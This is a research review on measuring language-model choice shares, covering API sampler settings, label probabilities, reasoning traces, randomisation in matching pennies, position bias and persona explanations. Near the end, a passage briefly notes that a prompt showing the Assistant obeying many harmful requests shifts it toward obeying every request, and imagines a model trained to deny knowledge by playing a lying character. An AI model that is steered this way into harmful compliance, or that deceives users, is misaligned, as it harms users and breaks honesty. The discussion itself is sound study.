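The test was less suited to detecting changes in strength. It adds up the shifts across all 105 country pairs, counting a shift toward the first country as positive and a shift toward the second as negative. If a lower temperature raised the favourite's share in every pair, many of these shifts would cancel, because the favourite is sometimes first and sometimes second. Trhlik and colleagues also left out the roughly 20 percent of trials in which the answer changed with the order of the options. Those trials are likely to include many of the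 near-ties, where a small change in the logits can reverse the majority.

The temperature sweep by Mazeika and colleagues concerns the mean utilities and does not show whether temperature changed the variances, which also affect the predicted shares.

Testing near-ties properly would take far more answers per question. Under the formula, a 55–45 split at T = 1 becomes 60–40 at T = 0.5. A difference of that size needs about 800 answers at each temperature to reach two standard errors. Mazeika and colleagues collected 20 answers per pair, and Trhlik and colleagues collected 40 per pair in each context.

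### Which commercial models still accept these settings?

Sampler settings are still standard options in requests to language models. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), part of a shared specification for such requests, lists an optional temperature from 0 to 2 and an optional top-p from 0 to 1. Individual models may reject or ignore these settings. In the hotel study, Reusens and colleagues could set a temperature for GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but many newer models are more restrictive.

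For its most recent models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values cause an error. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say the same three settings can also make requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, fail. The table summarises the rules for several models.

| Model | Temperature, top-p and top-k |
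|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Users can choose their own values |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Any value other than the default causes an error |
| Claude Sonnet 5, through OpenRouter | The request succeeds, but the settings have no effect |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | The settings can cause an error |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Users should omit them; some values cause an error |

The entry for Opus comes from Anthropic, and the one for Sonnet 5 comes from the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies.

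OpenAI released its current models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. It warns that support for settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models, so researchers should test each model before relying on a setting. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that more of OpenAI's reasoning models now accept temperature and top-p if the user sets the reasoning effort to "none". According to the post, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature by default, but GPT-5.5 does not.

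An ignored temperature setting is more dangerous than an error message because a researcher may not notice it. A temperature sweep of Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter would give the same split at every temperature, which a researcher might report as a very stable preference. Researchers can check for this with a question that the model is known to answer with A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time at T = 1. If the setting works and the model answers with one letter and no reasoning, the share of A answers should rise to 84.5 percent at T = 0.5. Two hundred answers at each temperature are usually enough to see the difference.

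On some models this check is impossible because the reasoning is always on. Anthropic doesn't let users switch off thinking in Claude Fable 5.2 or write the beginning of its answer. In the company's tests, asking the model to answer without deliberating did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above. Users can choose among five effort levels, which control how deeply the model thinks. Studies need to report the effort level, though it is no substitute for temperature. The default is high for Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so comparing the two models at their default settings would also compare two levels of effort. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic lets users turn off the thinking before an answer at high effort or below.

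Researchers who cannot control the sampler can still measure choice shares at the provider's setting. These shares describe what users of the service receive, but the logit gap cannot be calculated from them because the temperature is unknown. When the model reasons before answering, even the ranking of the options may depend on the setting. Researchers can instead vary the question, for example by improving option A in steps and recording how its share changes.

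They can also look for signs of truncation. If a service applies top-p at 0.9 to one-letter answers, no underlying share can fall between 90 and 100 percent. Across many questions with several hundred answers each, almost none of the measured shares should then fall just below 100 percent.

Models with downloadable weights avoid most of these problems. A researcher can read the two logits once and calculate the share at any temperature, or under any truncation rule, without sampling any answers. If the model reasons before answering, the researcher has to generate new answers at each setting, but still knows what the setting was.

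## Do answer probabilities, repeated samples and reasoned answers give the same split?

Researchers mainly obtain choice shares by reading the probabilities of the answer labels, counting the answers in repeated samples, or letting the model reason in writing and recording its final answer. If the model answers with one letter straight away, at a temperature of 1 and without truncation, the shares in repeated samples converge on the label probabilities. If the model writes other text before the letter, the methods can give widely different shares.

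### Counting sampled answers

Counting sampled answers works with any model, but a precise estimate takes many answers. In n independent draws from a model with a true share p, the observed share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 70–30 split, this error is 14 percentage points after ten draws, 4.6 after a hundred and 1.4 after a thousand.

If a model chooses A with 70 percent probability, only 27 percent of ten-answer samples will contain exactly seven A's. About 15 percent will contain five or fewer, so the preference for A will disappear or reverse in those samples. If the model chooses A with 60 percent probability, 38 percent of ten-answer samples will contain seven or more A's.

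Suppose a researcher knows that the true split is either 70–30 or 60–40, and concludes that it is 70–30 if at least 65 percent of the sampled answers are A. With 100 answers, this rule is wrong 12 percent of the time when the true split is 70–30 and 18 percent of the time when it is 60–40. With about 240 answers, both error rates fall to roughly 5 percent.

Comparing two models takes more answers, because both shares are uncertain. If the true shares are 70 and 60 percent, the expected difference is two standard errors with 180 answers from each model, but the observed difference will be smaller than that about half the time. With about 360 answers from each, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

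### Reading the label probabilities

Reading the label probabilities avoids sampling error. The researcher takes the model's next-token probabilities for "A" and "B" and rescales them to add up to one, which is called renormalising over the menu.

If A has a probability of 0.56 and B has 0.24, the renormalised split is 70–30. It is also 70–30 if A has 0.07 and B has 0.03, although 90 percent of the probability is then on other tokens, such as "I" or "Sure". *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines both a raw and a renormalised version of this measure, and reporting both shows how much probability the labels held. Services that force the output to be a valid label hide this information. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) explains that such constrained decoding masks and renormalises the probabilities at every position, so it computes its probabilities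 in a separate pass without the constraint.

One label can also correspond to several tokens, because many models have separate tokens for "A" with and without a space before it. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.40, " A" has 0.16 and "B" has 0.24. Counting only the versions without a space gives a 62.5–37.5 split, while adding up both versions of A gives 70–30. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, likewise add up the probabilities of several wordings of each answer. The choice of wordings still matters, because when they scored the answer words alone instead of the full answer line, the leading answer changed at up to 11 percent of the positions they checked.

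*HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a healthcare benchmark, scores answers by the geometric mean of their token probabilities, which keeps long answers from losing merely because they are long. This may help to pick the best answer, but it does not measure how often the model would give each one. Suppose A is a single token with a probability of 0.70 and B is two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The model writes B 30 percent of the time, but B's geometric mean is 0.55, which would turn the 70–30 split into 56–44.

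Many commercial services return only some of a model's token probabilities, or none. When *MORABLES* (2025) compared ways of reading answers, GPT-4o returned the 20 most probable tokens, while Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 returned no probabilities. A token with at least 5 percent of the probability is always among the top 20, so the 20-token limit seldom affects a 70–30 split unless most of the probability goes to tokens that aren't among the answer options.

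For lopsided splits, the result depends on how researchers estimate the probability of a missing label. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) divides the leftover probability equally among the missing labels, up to the probability of the least likely listed label. Suppose A has 0.90, B is missing and the 20 listed tokens add up to 0.96. B then receives 0.04, and the split is about 96–4. But B can't be more probable than the last token on the list, so if that token has a probability of 0.001, A's share is at least about 99.9 percent.

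### When the first token is not the answer

Researchers have often taken the label with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared this label with the option chosen in the written reply for six models. They used 414 survey questions on public issues, each in ten option orders, and trained a classifier to identify the option chosen in each reply. The label and the written choice differed in up to 66 percent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and in about 13 percent for the largest.

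Refusals explained part of the gap, since a model that declines to answer in writing still gives some probability to every label. The prompt also mattered. With the largest Llama 2 model, the first-token method picked C about 85 percent of the time when the prompt included a sample answer reading "Answer: C", and 32 percent of the time when the prompt simply told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly.

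These models date from 2023, but newer ones can have the same problem. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the most probable first token was a valid label. On MMLU exam questions, it was one 85.9 percent of the time for Qwen-2-7B but only 9.5 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Even a valid label can mislead. If only the first token is read, a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C" is counted as choosing A.

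The label probabilities were still informative. When Cappelletti and colleagues ignored all other tokens and took Llama's most probable label, it was correct 63.1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four options. The ranking of the labels can therefore be useful even when all their probabilities are low, but calculating choice shares also requires the ratios between those probabilities to be accurate.

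Cappelletti and colleagues then wrote the opening words of the model's reply themselves, ending in "my answer is:". The most probable next token was now a valid label in 99.3 percent of cases for Llama, but only 41.2 percent for Phi-4-14B, up from 10.7 percent. This slightly changes what is being measured, because the probabilities now describe a model that has already announced an answer, rather than one that can still refuse or discuss the options first.

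Label probabilities can closely match repeated answers if researchers read them at the token where the answer appears. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 96,800 journal articles from one to four stars, five times each. They searched each short reply for the score and read the probabilities at that token. These probabilities closely but not exactly matched the distribution of scores across repeated requests.

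The probabilities also varied between identical requests. For one article, the model gave the same three-star reply four times, twice with a probability of 82 percent and twice with 92 percent. Nearly all the remaining probability went to four stars, so the logit gap between the two scores was 1.5 at 82 percent and 2.4 at 92 percent. Reading a probability from a commercial service avoids the error that comes from sampling answers, but a single reading can still be off by this much.

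Asking the model to state its own percentages worked far worse. GPT-4o-mini's most common reply gave three stars a 40 percent chance, but when it scored those articles directly, over 90 percent of the scores were three stars. Sun and Zhang also found that GPT-4o's stated probabilities differed from how often it actually chose each option.

### Model belief

Sun and Zhang have a general method for replies with text before the choice. They find the pivot token, the first token that settles which option the model has chosen, and define "model belief" as the renormalised probabilities at that point:

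b(A) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

They use the term as a convenient label and take no position on whether models have beliefs.

They prove that the average of b(A) over many runs equals the share of runs that choose A, if the software samples at a temperature of 1 without truncation. Among runs that reach the pivot after the same preceding text, a fraction b(A) will choose A, because the software draws the pivot token from those probabilities. Averaging these fractions over all the preceding texts, weighted by how often each text occurs, gives A's overall share.

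The proof also shows how first-token readouts go wrong. Suppose 10 percent of replies begin with a label, and 70 percent of those choose A. The other 90 percent begin with "I would choose", and 40 percent of those choose A. The renormalised first-token probability of A is 70 percent, but A's overall share is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 43 percent.

Model belief is usually more precise than counting because it removes the randomness of the final draw. In a single run, the variances are related by

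Var(choice) = Var(b) + E[b(1 − b)],

where the last term is the average variance of the draw at the pivot. Counting includes both terms, while model belief leaves only Var(b).

Sun and Zhang tested this by asking GPT-4o to choose between Pampers nappies, Huggies nappies and neither, 1,000 times at each of 16 prices. The pivot came about six tokens into the reply on average. For Pampers, it was "P" after a marker for bold text and "Pamp" without one. Averaged over the prices, the variance for Pampers was 0.1109 for choices and 0.0046 for model belief, so only about 4 percent of the randomness arose before the pivot.

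Estimating price sensitivity to within 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence, took 5 runs per price with model belief and 93 with counting. Estimating it to within 5 percent took 16 and 383 runs. With the newer GPT-5.2, model belief needed about one-sixth as many runs as counting.

### How near-certain traces add up to 70–30

When a model reasons first, much more of the randomness can arise before the answer. Call one complete piece of written reasoning a trace, r. A's overall share is again an average, in which each trace counts in proportion to its probability, P(r):

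P(A) = Σ P(r) × P(A given r).

Suppose that the model assigns A a probability of 99 percent after 70 percent of its reasoning traces, and 1 percent after the other 30 percent. A's overall share is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, or about 70 percent. But a researcher who reads A's probability at the final answer in a single run will see either 99 or 1 percent. The logit gap in that run is 4.6 in one direction or the other, while the overall split corresponds to a gap of about 0.83.

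Only averaging the probabilities over many traces recovers the overall split. Averaging the logit gaps instead gives 0.7 × 4.6 − 0.3 × 4.6 = 1.84, which corresponds to a share of 86 percent.

The table compares this case with two others. The last column shows how many sampled answers it takes to match the precision of reading the answer probability once.

| A's probability at the end of the traces | A's overall share | Variance that arises before the answer token | Sampled answers equal to one reading |
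|---|---|---|---|
| 70% in every trace | 70% | 0% | One reading is exact |
| 90% in half, 50% in half | 70% | 19% | 5.3 |
| 99% in seven tenths, 1% in three tenths | 69.6% | 95% | 1.05 |

If the traces end in near-certainty, 100 readings of the final probability estimate the split only about as precisely as 105 counted answers. Unlike the counts, the readings show where the randomness arises, but not why, since one persona that comes up with different arguments could produce the same figures as several personas.

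A near-certain probability at the last token may also just mean that the model is repeating an answer it has already stated. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models given a finished chain of reasoning tend to copy an answer stated in it rather than retrace the steps. If the reasoning ends with "so I would choose A", a 99 percent probability for A mostly reflects that sentence, even if the decision was close a few lines earlier.

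Sun and Zhang note two practical obstacles with reasoning models: some services return only the final output, and a trace that weighs both options may have no clear pivot. Asking for the decision first makes the pivot easier to find but can miss points in the reasoning where runs would have diverged.

### When does a model settle on an answer?

Since the last token may come long after the decision, several studies of 2026 look for an earlier point at which the answer becomes stable. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B simple yes-or-no tasks, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to fill in several lines of working before the verdict. After every token, they computed

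δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no),

using the probabilities the model would give to each verdict at that point. They counted the model as committed from the first position where δ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2, or 88 percent, and never switched sides afterwards.

In the main tests, commitment came an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, which appeared about 37 to 54 tokens into the reply. In a replication with stricter formatting, commitment came only about 4 to 14 tokens before the verdict. The measure of commitment tracked the model's eventual answer even when that answer was wrong.

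This commitment can be identified only after the trace is complete. A simple rule that stopped once δ had been strong and steady for a few tokens predicted the eventual answer only about 52 percent of the time on the odd-or-even tasks, because δ often changed sign later. A strong probability midway through a trace may therefore still change. Zhang and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which gives one trace per question, so we can't learn from their results why different traces of the same question reach different answers.

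In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied longer reasoning by three models on maths, logic and science problems. They cut off each reasoning trace after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. In gpt-oss-20b's maths traces, confidence was mostly near its starting or final level, and the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 often settled after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent.

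If preference questions behave the same way, 70–30 splits would often come from traces that each end with the model nearly certain of one answer. But Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence by at least 50 percentage points, which makes large jumps more likely to appear in their sample. A question about which of two jokes is better also has no correct answer for the reasoning to find.

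Other experiments differ on when during the reasoning the answer is settled. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, fewer than 5 percent of the answers that ended up correct were already correct after the first reasoning step. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes to predict a model's decision from its internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning and 0.976 at the end. By contrast, in *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether a model would use an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning.

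An early decision of that kind cannot by itself explain a 70–30 split. Before the first token is sampled, every run of the same prompt has the same activations, apart from small numerical differences. Those activations can make A more likely overall, but they can't explain why some runs end in A and others in B. The runs can diverge only through the tokens sampled afterwards.

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could locate this divergence. It stops a trace at some point, samples many continuations from there and counts the final answers. This estimates A's probability given the reasoning so far, averaged over the ways the trace could continue. Forcing an immediate answer, as Scalena and colleagues do, can give a different number, because the rest of the reasoning might still change the answer.

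For a 70–30 question, these probabilities must average 70 percent over all traces at every stage. After the first sentence, the probability of A might be 90 percent in six tenths of the traces and 40 percent in the rest, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. By the end, most traces might be close to 0 or 100 percent. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues applied the method to sixteen models, but only on maths and science questions. Using it on a preference would take a lot of compute, since 50 continuations at each of ten points add 500 runs per trace. Each estimate near 70 percent would still have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points.

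## When is a split noise, and how random is the noise?

If a model answers A in 70 of 100 replies, a researcher may attribute the 30 B answers to noise, which can mean at least four things. The first is random sampling at decoding: given one exact prompt, the model assigns A a probability of 70 percent, so about 30 percent of sampled answers are B. The second is a fixed response to wording or option order. If the researcher uses ten versions of the question, the model may always pick A in seven of them and always pick B in the other three. The third is how an indifferent model breaks ties, perhaps at random or perhaps by picking whichever option comes first. The fourth is deliberate randomising, where the model tries to vary its answers because the prompt asks for it or because it has found no reason to favour one option.

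Only the draw at decoding is random in the ordinary sense. The other three shape the probabilities used in the draw. If they involve any real randomness, replies to the same prompt should vary, but in many experiments the replies hardly vary.

### A game that rewards unpredictability

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Joshua Foster, who also co-wrote the portfolio study discussed earlier, had models play a version of matching pennies. Two players, Row and Column, each choose an action at the same time. Row does better if their choices match, and Column if they differ. The table gives the prizes as multiples of a base amount, with Row's prize first.

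| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, each player mixes its two actions so that the opponent's two actions earn the same on average. Suppose Row plays Top with probability p. Column then earns p + 2(1 − p) from Left and 2p + (1 − p) from Right, which are equal when p is 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row earns kq + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom, which are equal when q is 1/k. Raising Row's prize k should therefore make Column play Left less often and leave Row at 50–50.

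Foster set k to 2, 4 and 8 and the base prize to $10, $100 and $1,000. Six models played both roles: the open-weight models Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, and the commercial models Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The prompt described the prizes without mentioning equilibrium or randomising. Each question had 12 versions, covering three pairs of letters as names for the actions, both ways of assigning each pair, and both orders of listing the actions. The open-weight models answered each version 40 times in fresh conversations, and the commercial models answered each 10 times.

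When the models reasoned first, none stayed near 50–50 as Row. At k = 8 they chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies, close to the 96 percent of human players who chose it in the 2001 experiment that supplied the game. Foster read a random sample of the replies. In all 16 from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8, the model worked out the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. In one of them, Gemma 4 noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, added "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

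### Even averages made of near-certain choices

At k = 2 the game is symmetric, so Row has no reason to favour either action. Gemma 4, after reasoning, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies as Row. Nemotron did so in 1,438, Qwen3.8 in 1,432, and each commercial model in at least 348 of 360. The order of the options therefore predicted almost every choice. Top came first in half of the versions, so its average share was about 50 percent for every model, which could be mistaken for the result of fair coin tosses.

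The 12 versions of the symmetric game form matching pairs, so the average is 50 percent however a model behaves. At k = 4, the average could have differed from 50 percent. The table shows how often three models, answering without reasoning, chose Top as Row at a base prize of $100.

| Model | Average share for Top | Lowest share in any version | Highest share in any version | Part of the variance that comes from differences between versions |
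|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 50.0% | 0% | 100% | All of it |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 53.8% | 27.5% | 80.0% | Less than a tenth |
| Qwen3.8 | 67.3% | 45.0% | 92.5% | Less than a tenth |

Gemma 4 chose Top every time Top came first and never when it came second. This makes it appear to play the equilibrium exactly, though its choices are not random within any one version of the prompt. Qwen3.8's share of 67 percent, close to the running example of 70–30, comes mostly from variation between replies to the same prompt, but its versions also differ by more than sampling error can explain. Across all three models, Foster found significant differences between versions in 35 of 36 tests. Nemotron responded mainly to the letters naming the actions, choosing an action 48 percentage points more often when it was called Z than when it was called W.

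Changing the temperature helps to distinguish random sampling during decoding from a fixed habit. When Foster raised it from 0.25 to the highest setting that still gave usable answers, the less common action's average share within a version rose from 9 to 31 percent for Qwen3.8, but only from 1.5 to 7 percent for Gemma 4. Gemma 4 also chose the first-listed action about as often as before, with its share going from 79 to 78 percent.

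### Can a model produce a 70–30 split on request?

A model might fail to randomise in the game because it picks the wrong strategy or because it can't carry out the right one. To isolate the second problem, Foster removed the opponent and told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability, ranging from 1/100 to 99/100, and the other letter otherwise.

No model reliably produced the requested mix. When the two probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 of their replies, and Haiku and Gemini did so in all 960 of theirs. Luna chose the less likely letter 6 times and Nemotron 46 times. A model following the instructions would have chosen the less likely letter in about 17 percent of replies.

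Requests for equal odds gave less extreme results, but these too depended on the order. Gemma 4's 75.2 percent share for the letter named in the instruction, mentioned in the first section, is an average of 53 percent when that letter came first and 97 percent when it came second. Gemini's average after reasoning was close to even at 51 percent, but its share was 35 percent in one order and 67 percent in the other.

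Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it chose A every time. When they swapped the two probabilities, it switched to B. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 0.70 and 0.30. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes the same mismatch for a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, where a model can repeat the figure but its token probabilities do not match it.

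Raising the temperature does not solve the problem. For some of the distributions that Jang and colleagues requested, the logits of the top two answers differed by more than 14. A 70–30 split requires a difference of 0.85 after dividing by the temperature, so the temperature would have to be about 17, but the service allowed at most 2.

Models can switch very abruptly from one answer to the other. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. The models almost never answered "1" when the requested probability was 49 percent, but almost always did when it was just above 50 percent. Setting Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum temperature made almost no difference.

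Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to be part of the cause. Jang and colleagues tested three models on five target distributions before and after this training, and on average all three were further from the targets afterwards. For the 70–30 target, the error rose from 3 to 30 percentage points for Mistral 7B and from 8 to 30 for Qwen2.5 7B. But it fell from 15 to 2 for Llama 3.1 8B, so some tuned models can produce this split.

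Models can match a target more closely when their earlier answers are in context, but they do so by keeping count. In Foster's ten-decision experiment from the first section, all 48 of Gemma 4's sequences with equal odds contained exactly five of each letter, while fair coin tosses would produce that split in only about 12. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that samples from larger models sometimes fit a target more closely than those from a true random sampler. A consistently closer fit would be a reason to doubt that the samples are random, since independent draws miss the target by a predictable amount.

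All six of Foster's models came close to the stated probabilities when they had a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. Their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what perfect randomising would give with so few replies. The results were mixed in the game, where the models had to decide whether to use the tool. Haiku drew a number almost every time and played close to the equilibrium. Gemma 4 drew one in only 7 percent of decisions at k = 4 and k = 8, and as Row it still chose Top at least 96 percent of the time.

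These results make it unlikely that a 70–30 split comes from a model deliberately mixing in that ratio. They also complicate the noise reading, which assumed a fair coin. In the first section's example, the model firmly favoured A in 40 percent of draws and tossed a fair coin in the rest, which gave A a 70 percent share. Under equal odds, however, Qwen3.8 chose the named letter 66.5 percent of the time. If the coin lands on A that often, a firm preference in only about 10 percent of draws is enough to produce the same share. If it lands on A 70 percent of the time, no preference is needed.

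### What happens with two identical options?

Buchanan and Foster tested tie-breaking by offering models the same portfolio as both option A and option B. Because the options are identical, any departure from 50–50 must come from the labels or their positions. The table shows the average probability of the less likely label over 170 such questions, for six open models and three prompt wordings; a fair coin would give 50 percent.

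| Model | Main wording | Compact wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 16% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40% | 24% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 40% | 20% |

When the two portfolios were the same, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 14B almost always picked one label, as did GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite under the main wording. With the compact wording, the average split was 64–36 for Ministral and 76–24 for Gemma 2. An indifferent model can therefore split its choices about 70–30, or almost always pick one label, instead of splitting them 50–50.

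In some rows, the wording matters as much as the model. Ministral seems to always choose the same label under the main wording, but under the compact wording it splits its choices nearly evenly, with a slight bias. How a model breaks ties between identical options may therefore not predict how it answers a differently worded question about real alternatives.

### How should the two orders be combined?

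Researchers usually deal with order effects by pooling, or averaging the choices over both orders. Suppose a model picks A in 98 percent of answers when A comes first and in 42 percent when A comes second. The average is 70 percent, which corresponds to a utility gap of 0.85. Pooling can create problems of its own, including cycles in majority choices.

The alternative is to average the log-odds, the logarithm of A's share divided by B's:

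1. When A comes first, the log-odds are ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89.
2. When A comes second, they are ln(0.42/0.58) = −0.32.
3. Their average is 1.78, which corresponds to a share of 86 percent.

Buchanan and Foster use this second method. They take the logit of label A minus that of label B in the original question, subtract the same difference after swapping the portfolios, and halve the result. This removes any advantage a label gets from its position and leaves the effect of the content. In the example, the content adds 1.78 to A's lead over B, and the first position adds another 2.11.

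The right average depends on the question. If half of a chatbot's users list A first and half list it second, 70 percent of them will get A. The 86 percent figure is a better estimate of how strongly the content favours A, provided that being listed first adds the same amount to an option's logit in both orders.

The model could also have a separate habit of choosing the first option regardless of content. Suppose it does this in 56 percent of answers, chooses A based on content in 42 percent and B based on content in 2 percent. A's share is again 98 percent when it comes first and 42 percent when it comes second. But among the answers that depend on content, A's share is 95 percent.

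| Assumption about position | Inferred share for A | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that follow position count as even coin tosses | 70% | 0.85 |
| Position adds a constant to the logit | 86% | 1.78 |
| Position decides 56 percent of answers and content the rest | 95% | 3.04 |

The two shares fit all three descriptions, so we need other pairs of options to choose between them. If a habit of picking the first option decided 56 percent of all answers, the first option would get a majority even when the second was far better. Buchanan and Foster tested seven open models for this by counting the pairs in which a model favoured the same position in both orders. They found none among the 1,260 pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. A position bonus that a strong preference can overcome therefore describes these models better than a fixed habit does.

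The bonus varies across questions. For Qwen3 8B, it averaged 0.30 in favour of the first option in the main set of portfolio pairs and about 1 in favour of the second in randomly chosen sets. Correcting each pair using the answers from both of its orders is therefore safer than subtracting one average from every question. The bonus also changed when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. It grew from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and switched from the first option to the second for Qwen3 8B.

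Averaging log-odds works best with label probabilities. With only ten sampled answers per order, if the true probability of A is 98 percent, all ten answers will be A 82 percent of the time, making the estimated log-odds infinite. Researchers who have only counts can instead fit one choice model to all the pairs, with a term for position.

### Does always picking "A" mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues treat always picking the same letter as a way of expressing indifference, so they average the shares and count the result as a tie.

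The arithmetic supports their account for exact ties. If the content favours neither option, a positional bonus of any size raises A's share in one order by as much as it lowers it in the other. The results for identical portfolios also fit their account, as do those for the symmetric game, in which the models took the first-listed action almost every time.

Yang and Zhang told Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose between two words with equal probability, using 11 pairs such as "sun" and "moon". It chose "sun" 98 percent of the time. Averaged over the 11 pairs, one word of each pair received 76 percent of the choices when it came first and 63 percent when it came second. But when the requested probability for those words fell to 49 percent, the model never chose them in any pair, even though they came first. A model's tendency to favor one word can thus decide nearly every answer in a tie, yet be overridden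 by a slight reason to choose the other.

The argument fails when position affects the choice more than a real preference does, as in the earlier example with a 54 percent average. The next table shows A's average share over the two orders for several preference strengths, assuming position adds a constant to the logit.

| A's share on content alone | No position bonus | Bonus of 2 | Bonus of 4 |
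|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 59% | 52% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 97% |

The average always puts the right option ahead, which helps explain why averaging improved the predictions of Mazeika and colleagues. But it understates the strength of preferences, especially moderate ones. With a bonus of 4, a 95 percent preference based on content alone shrinks to 63 percent.

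Buchanan and Foster found that position decided 42 percent of pairs with equal fitted utilities, where calling the result a tie is reasonable. It also decided 14 percent of the pairs in which one portfolio offered a higher return at a higher risk, and some of those results probably hide a preference. Gemma 4's immediate answers in matching pennies may also hide one. Its average share for Top was exactly 50 percent at k = 4 but rose to 92 percent at k = 8, as it would if a preference for Top had grown until it outweighed the bias toward the first position.

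Even if a model always picks the first option, a researcher can check for a hidden preference by improving the second option in small steps until the model switches, then repeating this with the order reversed. Suppose A needs an extra $100 to win from second place and B needs $300. The two amounts would be equal if the model were indifferent between A and B. Here, being listed first is worth $200, the average of the two amounts, and the model values A at $100 more than B.

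## Can different personas be behind different samples of the same prompt?

On the persona reading, the thirty B answers in a 70–30 split come from a different character than the seventy A answers. The main sources for this reading don't describe each conversation as starting with a character already in place, the way a person who answers a survey already has opinions. When the model answers immediately with one letter, how language models work rules out a character that was already in place.

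### Where the persona reading comes from

Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to an improvising actor who works out a character during the show, rather than one who has studied a part in advance. They describe the chatbot as maintaining a "superposition of simulacra", a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far. They also mention that a chatbot playing twenty questions could easily settle on one object by writing its name in a monologue hidden from the user and then sticking to it.

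*The Persona Selection Model* applies a similar idea to training. Learning to predict text gives a model many hypotheses about the Assistant, for example that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Developers then train the model on sample replies, and each reply is evidence for the hypotheses that made it likely and against the others. After training, the text of a conversation continues to shift the probability of each hypothesis. A prompt that shows the Assistant obeying many harmful requests is strong evidence that it obeys every request.

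The post doesn't estimate how much the remaining versions of the Assistant differ. If each version always makes the same choice, a 70–30 split between A and B requires versions that prefer B to hold 30 percent of the weight. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that a model trained only to predict text is a mixture of human speakers, while training it as an assistant gives it one personality that depends little on context. This is a reason to doubt that assistants vary enough to produce such a split. Their evidence comes from seven pairs of models continuing human conversations, so it bears more directly on variety in language than on disagreement over choices.

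*The Persona Selection Model* also leaves open whether something outside the personas selects among them. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who lies, or it could learn to switch from Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who would be telling the truth. If a question's wording determined which character answered, the model would answer each wording consistently, and a 70–30 split would appear only when a researcher pooled answers across wordings.

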